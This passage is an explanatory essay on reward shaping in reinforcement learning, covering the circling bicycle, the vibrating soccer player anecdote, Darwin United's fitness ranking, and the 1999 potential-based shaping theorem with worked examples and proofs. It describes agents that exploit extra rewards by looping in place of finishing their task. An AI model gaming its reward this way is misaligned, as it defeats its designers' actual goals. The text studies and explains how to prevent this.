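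The most likely explanation is therefore that the agent already tended to ride in wide curves and the new reward did too little to straighten them. The agent was rewarded for half of every lap and not penalised for the other half, and with discounting, the curve and the straight line were worth nearly the same. If this is right, Randløv and Alstrøm were correct to say that the reinforcement function rewarded the behaviour. But it does not follow that the agent had learned that circling for ever was worth more than arriving, and the arithmetic is evidence against that stronger claim.

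### How later accounts changed the story

Klassen's slides nevertheless present the stronger claim. They replace the bicycle's plain with a chain of four states and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move gives a reward of -1, except the last one, which enters the goal and gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each move to the right. A move to the right now gives 2 and a move to the left still gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. Rewards are not discounted, so the agent can keep increasing its total reward by postponing the goal for as long as it likes. Klassen writes that it is now "better for the bicycle to try to go in a circle".

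The chain is a sound illustration of a positive reward cycle, and much easier to check than a bicycle. But it assumes no discounting, and the real case depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 in the same chain, an agent next to the goal gets 100 for entering it and about 49 for going back and forth forever. The loop wins only when the discount factor is above roughly 0.995. Klassen presents the bicycle as evidence that the problem is not "just a contrived artificial example", and he is right that an agent with a one-sided reward did go round in circles, but the chain's explanation doesn't apply to the bicycle without changes.

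The agent circled because Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The reward for balancing was not the cause, since it consisted only of a penalty for falling, which circling could not turn into a gain. If they had rewarded the agent for every second it stayed upright, a circle would have brought as much reward as any other ride of the same length, and the agent would not have needed to approach the goal at all.

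The 1,700 practice rides Cook complained about and the 500 in Randløv's article both refer to an agent learning to ride a bicycle, and Randløv's figure explicitly covers only balancing. Neither figure measures how long the agent circled or how much harm the faulty reward did. Cook was comparing methods of control. He objected both to the long practice that reinforcement learning needed and to analysing the exact equations of motion for each bicycle. As his title suggests, he thought a controller of two artificial neurons could do the job.

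### Riding and searching without a reward for progress

Randløv's follow-up returned to balancing and tried to speed up learning without changing the rewards. Besides the usual table of how good each action is in each state, the agent kept a second table of how good each action is after the previous action. It added the two values, with a parameter β setting the second table's influence. If one action tended to bring good results after another, the agent became more likely to repeat the pair, whatever state it was in. Randløv regarded these habits as macro-actions, sequences of actions that the agent can use as a unit. She thought they would suit emergencies on a bicycle, when the last few actions may be a better guide to what to do next than the position is.

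Small values of β, up to about 0.03, sped up learning on the bicycle, and larger ones slowed it. She averaged each result over 200 runs. The largest gain came on a task like the ride to the goal but without the balancing. The agent had to cross a square 10 metres wide to reach a target 40 centimetres wide, moving 30 centimetres at a time in any of 36 directions. The agent with habits learned this in 2.7 blocks of ten trials, compared with 397 for the ordinary method.

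The gain makes sense because an agent that picks a new random direction at every step keeps undoing its own progress, while one that tends to keep its direction soon reaches the other side of the square. Randløv had expected habits to help exploration in this way. They did not help on another standard problem, in which an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, so they are not a general substitute for guidance from the designer.

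In every task that had a goal, she penalized the agent for each step short of it. The penalty was 0.1 in the square and on the grids, and 1 on the race track and with the car. An agent going in a loop would lose reward on every lap, so none of these tasks could have repeated the bicycle's fault, whether or not the bicycle was the reason for her choice. In Randløv (2000), *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, she moved the help for the learner out of the reward altogether, as the title indicates.

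Other researchers later dropped shaping from the bicycle task, according to Weyrer and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a controller that kept a simulated bicycle upright and on a set path at speeds from 2 to 7 metres per second. In *CycleRL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in a detailed physics simulator and presented their system as the first to use deep reinforcement learning to transfer bicycle control from simulation to reality.

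## The soccer player said to vibrate against the ball

Ng, Harada and Russell told the story of the vibrating soccer player in their 1999 paper on safe reward shaping. In their account, a soccer-playing program received an extra reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. They cited a personal communication from David Andre and Astro Teller as their source. The story is therefore much less well documented than that of the circling bicycle, which Randløv and Alstrøm described in print themselves, along with the reward that encouraged it.

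A personal communication is a conversation or message that other readers cannot consult. A brief search turned up no first-hand account by Andre or Teller, so the size of the reward, the learning method and the length of training are unknown. There is still some reason to trust the story, because Andre worked in the computer science division at Berkeley, as did Ng, Harada and Russell, so they probably heard it from someone who had seen the program play.

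Later versions of the story add details but no evidence. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied an objective as written but not its purpose, describes a "soccer robot" that learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible. The list credits Ng and his colleagues. In *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) adds, without giving a source, that the agent never tries to score.

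Both retellings also include the bicycle story, where they can be checked, and both get a detail wrong. In the list, the bicycle circles the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point. In Parr's slides, the extra reward is for balancing, but the reward that caused the circling was for riding towards the goal. The robot and the complete lack of interest in scoring may also be errors introduced in retelling the soccer story.

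### Team Darwin United

Andre and Teller did publish a paper about soccer-playing programs, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999). It describes a team they entered in the simulator league of RoboCup-98, a robot soccer competition held in Paris. Programs in this league control simulated players, so the team involved no physical robots.

Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by selection, rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Each of a team's eleven players had its own program, which ran every tenth of a second and returned one action, normally a turn, a dash or a kick. After playing, each team received a score called its fitness, and teams with better fitness had more influence on the next generation. Crossover created new teams by exchanging pieces of code between two teams, and mutation did so by replacing a piece of code with a random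 one. The players kept no Q-values and did not discount later rewards.

Selection could still produce a vibrating player. If the fitness score counts touches, a program that touches the ball more often leaves more descendants, whether or not its team wins. The difference in method therefore doesn't rule out a connection with the anecdote. But Andre and Teller don't mention vibrating in *Evolving Team Darwin United* or its preprint, and nothing in either text shows that the anecdote is about this team. The anecdote could come from an early, abandoned version of the team or from a different program.

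Andre and Teller added lesser rewards for the familiar reason that success was hard to find. In the preprint, they call scoring even once "a needle in a haystack search problem" for a team that starts from nothing. They wanted to refute a claim by Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso that it was futile to learn intelligent play directly from the simulator's basic actions. Even so, they gave the first generation simple subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it, because genetic programming was very slow to find these. Writing the subroutines took about two hours, and evolution could change them afterwards.

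### What earned a good score

Lower fitness was better, so the items in the score work like penalties. The published paper lists six of them, from the least to the most important:

| Item | How it works | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Starts at 1.0 and falls only if the player moves and sees the ball closer than it was at the start | 1/1000 |
| Kicking the ball | Runs from 0.0 to 1.0, and penalises a player for not kicking when the ball is within reach | 1/100 |
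| Sides | Grows with the time the ball spends in the team's own half | 1/10 |
| Being "alive" | Adds 1.0 unless the player turns at least once and runs forward at least once | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Scoring a goal | Subtracts 1 for each goal the team scores | 1 to 10 |
| Winning the game | Adds 10 for a win, 30 for a tie and 40 for a loss | None given |

The kicking item comes closest to the reward in the anecdote. As the published paper describes it, a player that tapped the ball continually would do well on this item because it would never miss a chance to kick. In the preprint, which is more specific, the item starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1.0 if the player repeatedly fails to kick a ball within reach. It falls towards 0.0 only if the player repeatedly kicks the ball and sees it roll a minimum distance, just beyond kicking range.

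This condition would block vibrating, because the ball never rolls far enough when a player keeps it at its feet. Andre and Teller give no reason for the condition. They may have added it after watching a player vibrate, but that is conjecture, and a simpler possible reason is that a kick that leaves the ball where it was does nothing for the team. The condition would still allow a slower loop, in which a player kicks the ball out of range, runs after it and kicks it again.

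### How the ranking limits a loop

The scales protect against such loops whatever the details of the kicking rule. Each item occupies roughly its own decimal place in the total, so a more important item outweighs all the lesser ones together. Kicking can change a player's fitness by at most 0.01. Kicking, getting near the ball and keeping it in the other half are together worth at most 0.111, while a single goal is worth 1, so a team that can score gains nothing by giving up goals for touches. Andre and Teller write that once a team can score, the other factors have no "appreciable effect on fitness".

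This defence differs from that of the 1999 theorem, in which the extra rewards around a loop cancel. The ranking allows a loop to earn something but limits the total. The limit matters more than the small size of each reward, because without it, a thousand touches worth a thousandth of a goal each would still be worth as much as a goal.

The ranking is slightly less strict than it looks. In the preprint, the bonus for goals is capped at 10, so a team that scores ten goals and loses gets 40 − 10 = 30, the same as a team that plays a goalless tie. The lesser items then decide between them. Without the cap, a team that lost with eleven goals would rank above one that played a goalless tie.

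The ranking is weakened a little more because a team's total fitness is its average over several games. Turning a tie into a win adds 20 points to that game's score, so a tactic that makes this half a percentage point more likely adds 0.1 points on average. Keeping the ball near the other team's goal can add nearly as much. The ranking holds for the result of any one game, but a large gain on a lesser item can outweigh a tiny difference in the chance of winning.

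The lesser items matter most in early generations, when no team scores. Suppose the kicking item simply counted touches. A vibrating player could then move the item from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.0, which at a scale of 1/100 would improve its fitness by 0.005. Among teams that did nothing else useful, selection would favour this. But a team could gain just as much by keeping the ball, on average, a twentieth of the field's length nearer the other goal, so even in these generations vibrating would lose to any play that moved the ball forward by more than that.

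Andre and Teller also made the teams qualify for each game. A new team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, a test that a team that only tapped the ball would have failed. It then had to score against "kicking posts", players that stood still and kicked the ball away whenever it came close. It next played the 1997 champions, from Humboldt University in Germany, and only a team that scored against them went on to three games against other successful teams. A team that failed at any stage received the worst possible fitness for the games it missed.

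The resulting team, Darwin United, did respectably at RoboCup-98. Andre and Teller report that it won one game, lost one and drew one, and that 17 teams placed above it. It drew with the team that won their initial group, holding it off with an offside trap, a way of catching attackers in an illegal position. The trap had evolved in games against the 1997 champions. None of the six reward items mentions offside, which suggests that the lesser rewards had not fixed the style of play. The result is little evidence about the reward ranking itself, because Andre and Teller report no comparison with a team evolved without it.

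### A reward for touches, with and without a limit

A small example shows how a touch reward can go wrong and how much a limit helps. The numbers are invented, except that a player acts every tenth of a second, as in the simulator, or 300 times in 30 seconds. Suppose a goal earns 1, each touch earns 0.05, and play restarts after every goal. An attacking player needs 100 actions and 10 touches to score each goal. A vibrating player touches the ball on every other action and never scores.

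| Player | Goals | Touches | Total with no limit | Total with touch rewards limited to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking | 3 | 30 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Vibrating | 0 | 150 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The vibrating player earns far more reward than the attacker when every touch is rewarded, but far less when only the first ten are. The limit also works for other players. If touches can add at most 0.5 in total, a player that scores one more goal than another gains 1 for the goal and loses at most 0.5 in touch rewards.

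The designer could instead reduce the reward for each touch. In this example, attacking earns more than vibrating if the reward per touch is below 0.025. For a weaker player that needs 1,000 actions and 100 touches to score a goal, the reward must be below 0.0025. For a beginner that cannot score at all, vibrating earns more at any positive reward. The right size therefore depends on a skill the player has yet to learn, while a limit on the total works at any skill level.

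The type of limit matters too. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that learns to kick a ball towards a goal. Its reward grows with the speed of the ball in the goal's direction, but the designers capped this reward at 6.0 to keep the robot from exploiting it with excessive speeds. The cap limits how much the robot can earn from the ball's speed at any one moment, but not how often, so by itself it would not stop a loop. The robot also receives a reward of 1 at every time step in which its head camera has the ball in view, which it could keep collecting by standing still and watching the ball.

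Discounting favors the vibrating player's loop, whereas it counted against the bicycle's circling. A touch is rewarded immediately, while a goal takes 100 actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and play that continues indefinitely, vibrating yields more than attacking if the reward for a touch exceeds about 0.015, compared with 0.025 without the discount. If the anecdote is accurate, the soccer player may well have found the best policy for its reward, though the bicycle probably had not.

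A limit on the total is also harder to build into reinforcement learning than into genetic programming. Andre and Teller could add up a player's record after the game and limit the total then. A reinforcement learner receives its rewards step by step, so with a limit, the same touch earns 0.05 the tenth time and nothing the eleventh. For the task to remain an MDP, the state has to include the number of touches so far, just as the state on the grid had to include whether the agent held the key.

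Even with that information, the limit can change the best behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99 again and touch rewards limited to 0.5, a player that attacks from the start has a return of about 0.915. A player that first taps the ball ten times, using up its allowance in 20 actions, and then attacks has a return of about 0.935. The limit stops the player from vibrating forever, but vibrating for two seconds before attacking still gives a higher return.

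## The 1999 theorem on which extra rewards are safe

Even a limit on touch rewards changes the soccer player's best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell looked for extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a paper at the 1999 International Conference on Machine Learning, they proved that extra rewards do this if they are differences between numbers assigned to the states, and that any other extra reward changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

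### The question and the two anecdotes

The original task, M, has reward R. The designer trains the agent on a second task, M′, which has the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor but has reward R + F. The goal is still for the agent to do well in M. Bahrpeyma (2026), in a review of the field titled *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, organises the theory around two questions: when a solution to M′ also solves M, and when M′ is easier to solve. The 1999 theorem answers only the first question.

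The theorem is for a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities, and perhaps not the task reward either, and so wants an F that is safe whatever they turn out to be. A designer who could already solve M wouldn't need the theorem, because they could solve the task with and without F and compare the results.

In their abstract, Ng, Harada and Russell trace well-known "bugs" like those of the bicycle and the soccer player to extra rewards of the wrong form. Both examples fit, because neither agent lost any reward by undoing its progress. The bicycle is the weaker example, because its extra reward had the wrong form but may not have changed the optimal policy.

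### The theorem and its conditions

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. A shaping reward is potential-based if some potential satisfies

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every move from a state s to a state s′. The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so two actions that lead from s to the same next state earn the same extra reward.

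The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. It treats the states, the actions and the discount factor as fixed.

- **Sufficiency:** if F is potential-based, M and M′ have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities and the task reward.
- **Necessity:** if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of M′ is optimal in M.

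Klassen states the theorem for a finite number of states, with no further condition if γ is less than 1. If γ equals 1, returns can grow without limit, so the theorem requires an absorbing state that every policy reaches with probability 1 from every starting state. The formula for F then has to hold only for moves that start outside the absorbing state. Bahrpeyma points out that the potential must also stay fixed while the agent learns.

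### Why the extra rewards cancel

Leave out the discount for a moment, and suppose an agent goes from state A to B, then to C, and back to A. Its extra rewards are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens on a cycle of any length, just as a hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended. Parr uses these zero-sum cycles to introduce the theorem.

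The bicycle's reward lacked this penalty for moving away from the goal. The soccer player's reward for touching the ball can take the same form. Every state in which the player is touching the ball has a potential of 0.05, and every other state has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the player gains 0.05 when it makes contact and loses 0.05 when it breaks contact, so touching the ball repeatedly earns no more than touching it once.

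With a discount, later rewards count for less, and the factor γ in the formula makes up for this. Over n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, the agent collects

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of consecutive steps, so the total after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows, and the total over an endless run is −Φ(s₀).

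The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy receives the same total extra reward from a given start. Adding the same amount to every policy's return cannot change which policy has the highest return.

An agent can still earn a positive extra reward on each round of a loop, even if the loop is standing still. If γ is 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with potential −10 earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on each step. If it stays forever, the discounted extra rewards add up to 0.1/0.01 = 10. But an agent that leaves at once and goes to a goal with potential 0 also collects a discounted total of 10, only sooner. Standing still brings no advantage, because the total does not depend on what the agent does.

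Parr notes that practitioners sometimes skip the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though the agent discounts its rewards. This can change the agent's best policy if the potential is badly chosen. Suppose a start state with potential 0 has two neighbours: a goal with potential 0, where the agent earns a task reward of 1, and a dead end that the designer has mistakenly given a potential of 9. Without γ in the formula, the agent earns 9 by entering the dead end and nothing for staying there, so its best policy is to enter and never leave. With γ = 0.99 in the formula, it earns 8.91 on entering and then loses 0.09 for every step it stays. The discounted losses add up to 8.91, so the dead end yields a total of 0 and the goal is the better choice.

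### A corridor with a bonus and with potentials

The chain of four cells and a goal from Klassen's slides is a good test because a reader can work out every return by hand. As before, each move earns −1, or 100 if it enters the goal, and the bonus adds 3 to every rightward move except the one into the goal.

An agent in the leftmost cell that walks straight to the goal has a return of

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

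and one that steps right and left for ever has a return of

(2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, the walk is worth about 103 and the loop about 51. With γ = 0.999, the walk is worth about 106 and the loop about 501. (The agent can add about 3 to the loop's value by first moving two cells to the right.) As on the grid, whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor.

Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four cells and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.99, a move from the leftmost cell to its neighbour earns −1 + 0.99 × 3 = 1.97, almost as much as with the bonus. The move back earns −1 − 3 = −4, or −3.96 when discounted by one step, so the round trip earns 1.97 − 3.96 = −1.99. It earned the same before the designer added anything, since −1 − 0.99 = −1.99.

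| Extra reward | Walk to the goal, γ = 0.99 | Endless loop, γ = 0.99 | Walk to the goal, γ = 0.999 | Endless loop, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | −100 | 97 | −1,000 |
| Bonus of 3 | 103 | 51 | 106 | 501 |
| Potentials | 94 | −100 | 97 | −1,000 |

The potentials leave all four returns unchanged because the leftmost cell has a potential of 0. For a start in any other cell, they would shift every policy's return by the same amount.

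The agent still gets the encouragement the designer intended. Its first three moves to the right earn 1.97, 1.94 and 1.91 instead of −1 each. The last move offsets these gains, because entering the goal earns 100 − 9 = 91 instead of 100.

Klassen's own version has no discount and gives the goal a potential of 9, the same as the cell beside it. Each rightward move except the last earns 2, and the last earns 100, just as with the bonus. The only difference is that a leftward move earns −4 instead of −1, and this alone stops the loop from producing a net gain.

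Strictly speaking, however, the theorem doesn't cover this undiscounted corridor. When γ = 1, it requires every policy to reach the absorbing state, and an agent that steps right and left for ever, the behaviour the example warns against, never does.

A direct calculation can replace the theorem here. The undiscounted potentials add at most 9 to the agent's total reward, however long it moves, while every move before the last subtracts 1. The total for an endless loop therefore falls without limit, whereas with the bonus it rose. Alternatively, the designer can assume that every move has a small chance of going the wrong way. Even an agent that always tries to go left then eventually reaches the goal, so every policy reaches it and the theorem applies.

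### Sufficiency, line by line

The cancelling sum already contains the main idea of a proof. Klassen goes through another one that starts from the Bellman equation, and it shows what happens to the value of each action. The optimal Q-values of the original task satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The probabilities add up to 1, so Φ(s) can go inside the sum:

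Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again. The part taken away can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ and so cannot affect which one is best:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F, and the difference Q\* − Φ now appears on both sides. Write Q′ for this difference, and the equation becomes

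Q′(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task M′, so Q′ gives the optimal Q-values of M′ if the equation has no other solution. To show this for γ below 1, suppose two bounded solutions differ by at most D. Putting both into the right-hand side multiplies their difference by at most γ. Since the right-hand side returns each solution unchanged, they differ by at most γD, then by at most γ²D, and so on. These bounds shrink to zero, so the two solutions are the same.

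The result is the identity

Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, including any ties, so M and M′ have the same optimal policies.

The third cell of the corridor, which has a potential of 6, provides a check. With γ = 0.99 and no extra reward, stepping right and continuing to the goal is worth 98, while stepping left first and then turning round is worth about 94.06. Adding the potential-based reward lowers both values by 6, to 92 and about 88.06, so the gap between them remains about 3.94.

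When γ equals 1, the identity holds in this form only if the absorbing state has a potential of 0. In the undiscounted corridor, walking from the leftmost cell to the goal earns 97 without shaping and 106 with it, even though the leftmost cell has a potential of 0. The extra 9 is the goal's potential. Without a discount, only differences between potentials matter, so the designer can subtract 9 from all of them. The goal then has a potential of 0 and the leftmost cell has −9, so the identity gives 97 − (−9) = 106.

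### Policies that are only nearly optimal

The identity holds for every policy, as Klassen remarks, because every policy collects the same total extra reward from a given state. A policy that falls short of the best return in M′ by some amount therefore falls short of the best return in M by the same amount. This matters because a learning agent seldom finds the exact optimum. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, prove a version of this result for extra rewards that can depend on the agent's whole history.

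The bonus in the corridor gives no such protection, even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. With γ = 0.995, walking to the goal is still the best policy and is worth about 104.5, while moving two cells to the right and then looping forever is worth about 103.7. An agent that learned the loop would be within 1% of the optimum in the task it was trained on, but in the original task the loop is worth −200 and the walk 95.5.

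If the experimenter counts only the rewards of the first n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains after the cancellation. It depends on where the agent is when the count stops, so an agent can gain a little by ending in a state with a high potential. Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent that maximises the shaped return over n steps loses at most 2γⁿΦ_max of the task return over those steps, where Φ_max is the largest absolute value of the potential. With Φ_max = 9 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 6.6 after 100 steps and less than 0.001 after 1,000.

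### Why no other form is safe in every task

The proof of necessity reverses the cancelling-sum argument. If F is potential-based, every endless path from a given state collects the same total extra reward. Suppose instead that two paths from the same state collect different totals. A task could then be designed in which the agent must choose between those paths and the task reward slightly favours the one with the smaller total. The extra reward would make the agent choose the wrong path.

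Lidayan and colleagues give a construction of this kind and model it on the 1999 proof. (Russell is an author of both papers.) Their setting is more complicated because their states include the agent's history, but the construction carries over to ordinary states. Assume that γ is less than 1, and pick a state u where the agent can stay for ever by repeating an action a. For every state s, define

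Φ(s) = −[ F(s, a, u) + γF(u, a, u) + γ²F(u, a, u) + … ]

This potential is minus the total extra reward for stepping from s to u and staying there. If F has a bounded potential, it must be this one, because a potential-based F adds up to −Φ(s) along every endless path from s.

If F is not potential-based, the formula must fail for some move. Call it the move from s₁ to s₂ by an action b, and let Δ be the size of the failure:

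Δ = F(s₁, b, s₂) − [ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ]

We can build a task around this move. In s₁, action a leads straight to u and earns a task reward of Δ/2. Action b earns nothing and leads to s₂, from which the agent can only go on to u, again for nothing. Once in u, it stays there.

| Choice in s₁ | Return in the original task | Return with F added |
|---|---|---|
| Action a, straight to u | Δ/2 | Δ/2 − Φ(s₁) |
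| Action b, by way of s₂ | 0 | Δ − Φ(s₁) |

If Δ is positive, action a is better by Δ/2 in the original task, and action b is better by Δ/2 once the designer adds F. If Δ is negative, the preferences are the other way round, and F still reverses them. Either way, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. (The sketch takes s₁, s₂ and u to be three different states. A complete proof also has to deal with cases where they coincide.)

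The corridor's bonus of 3 gives a numerical example, with the goal as u. Moving into the goal or staying there earns no bonus, so the construction gives every state a potential of 0. The move from the first cell to the second earns 3 where the formula gives 0, so Δ is 3. In the resulting task, an agent in the first cell can take a shortcut to the goal for a reward of 1.5 or go through the second cell for a reward of 0. It takes the shortcut without the bonus, but the bonus raises the detour's reward to 3, so the agent takes the detour instead.

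This task has no loop, but an extra reward can still fail by making one route to the same place more attractive than another.

### What partial knowledge of the task changes

The 1999 version of necessity assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so the counterexample can include any transitions, even a shortcut that the corridor doesn't have. In a grid, it could let the agent jump from one corner to the other.

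Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, closed most of this gap. They let the designer rule out some transitions in advance, such as jumps between distant cells, while leaving open where the walls are and how reliably the agent moves. They proved that bounded potential-based shaping is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies in every task that remains possible. The proof assumes that whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, the agent could have a different action for each. A grid satisfies this because the agent can choose its direction.

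The corridor bonus is unsafe even when the environment is known to be a corridor. With γ at 0.99, the bonus was harmless when the reward for reaching the goal was 100. If that reward is lowered to 30, walking to the goal is still clearly best in the original task, with a return of about 26 against −100 for looping. The bonus raises the return for walking to 35, but looping, which doesn't depend on the goal's reward, still returns about 54 with the two extra steps to the right. The same bonus therefore keeps the agent from the goal after a change to the task reward alone.

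But with the original reward of 100 and γ = 0.99, the same bonus leaves every best move unchanged, although it is not potential-based. This does not contradict the theorem, which implies only that an F of the wrong form fails in some task. Ng, Harada and Russell write in their abstract that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP. One such assumption would be that the goal reward lies in the range where the bonus is safe, which begins at about 49 in the corridor with γ = 0.99.

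Rescaling the task reward is also harmless. Doubling every reward in a task, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged and is equivalent to adding F = R. This F is not usually a difference of potentials, and it is safe only because it matches the task reward. If the task reward were −R/2 and F stayed the same, the sum would be R/2, and the agent would seek what the task penalises.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Potential-based shaping preserves them for every task. Which other transformations do so depends on the task, so a designer has to know something about the solution to use one. Andre and Teller relied on such knowledge when they kept their lesser soccer rewards below the value of a goal.

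With potentials, the designer needs no such knowledge to be safe, because even a potential that favours all the wrong states leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Parr warns, however, that a terrible potential can slow learning and make the agent waste effort exploring in the wrong places. The theorem does not limit how long the agent takes to find the optimal policy.

### Earlier forms of the idea

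Researchers in dynamic programming, which solves MDPs whose transition probabilities are known, had long replaced one task with an equivalent one. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus (1975) sought to reduce computing time by converting a process into an equivalent one that might be easier to solve. He considered several transformations and examined whether they reduced certain measures of the transition matrix. One transformation lowers the probability that a state leads back to itself. Both his paper and the 1999 paper solve an altered task in place of the original. However, his abstract does not describe adding a difference of potentials to the rewards, so it is not good evidence that he had the shaping formula.

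The formula has a clear precedent in shortest-path theory. Johnson's algorithm, a standard method from 1977, assigns a number h to every junction in a network and changes the length of each road from x to y by adding h(x) − h(y). Along any route, the intermediate numbers cancel, so all routes between the same two junctions change by the same amount and the shortest one stays the shortest. Johnson used this to remove negative lengths, which faster algorithms cannot handle. A shortest-path problem is a deterministic, undiscounted MDP, and if the lengths are treated as costs, Johnson's change is potential-based shaping with Φ = h.

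Physicists have used a similar freedom for even longer. In classical mechanics, a system follows a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, which means that small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged. The action is the sum over time of another quantity, the Lagrangian. Adding the rate of change of some function of position and time to the Lagrangian changes the action only by the difference between the function's values at the two ends of the path, so the system follows the same path. Jenner and colleagues match the reward to the Lagrangian and the return to the action. They use this correspondence to derive potentials that also depend on the time step or on the agent's action.

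## Choosing a potential and measuring the gain, 1999 to 2003

Every potential is safe under the theorem, but some, such as a potential of zero everywhere, give the agent no guidance. A designer also needs to know what a good potential looks like, how large it should be, and how much faster the agent will learn with it. Ng, Harada and Russell began to answer these questions in their 1999 paper.

### The ideal potential

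The best candidate is the optimal value function V\*. V\*(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and acts optimally from then on, so it equals the largest optimal Q-value in s. Klassen notes in his slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that with Φ = V\*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, which would make learning easy. The identity from the previous section becomes

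Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

so the best action in each state has a value of zero and every worse action has a negative value.

In the corridor with γ = 0.99, the four cells have values of about 94.06, 96.02, 98 and 100. With these values as potentials, a step right from the third cell earns −1 + 0.99 × 100 − 98 = 0, and a step left earns −1 + 0.99 × 96.02 − 98, or about −3.94. The move into the goal also earns 100 − 100 = 0.

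The Bellman equation also becomes simpler, because the best continuation from every state has value zero. The term for the next state drops out, and the value of an action is its average immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to pass credit back from a distant goal. It still has to learn which action in each state has an average reward of zero, because V\* ranks states rather than actions and the agent doesn't know where an action leads until it tries it. One try of each action is enough in the corridor, but a slippery floor requires several because a good action sometimes has a bad result.

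A designer who knew V\* would already have mostly solved the task, so the practical advice is to approximate V\*.

### The 1999 grid experiments

Ng, Harada and Russell tested this advice on a square grid laid out like the earlier example. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent went in a random direction. Every step earned a reward of −1, with no discounting.

To estimate V\*, they reasoned that an agent trying to approach the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step. It should therefore need about its distance divided by 0.8 steps to get there:

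Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8

The Manhattan distance counts moves along the grid, without diagonals. On a five-by-five grid, the starting corner is eight moves from the goal, so its potential is −10. The estimate is good but not perfect. If the random direction is equally likely to be any of the four, the average progress is 0.8 in the interior, where random moves lead toward the goal as often as away from it. It falls to 0.75 along the two walls that meet at the goal, because more random moves there lead away from the goal than toward it.

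They compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀ as the potential, and with half of Φ₀. The next table shows the reward an agent in the interior receives on a single step.

| Potential | Lands one cell nearer | Lands one cell farther | Average when trying to approach | Average when trying to retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Half of Φ₀ | −0.375 | −1.625 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
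| Φ₀ | 0.25 | −2.25 | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent learns nothing about direction from a single step. With Φ₀, an attempt to approach earns zero on average, as the best action would with the ideal potential. Half of Φ₀ halves the difference in reward between approach and retreat, but approach still earns more, so the designer doesn't need to get the scale exactly right.

Their other test was a grid with four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The state had to include which flags the agent already held. Here the potential counted subgoals:

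Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

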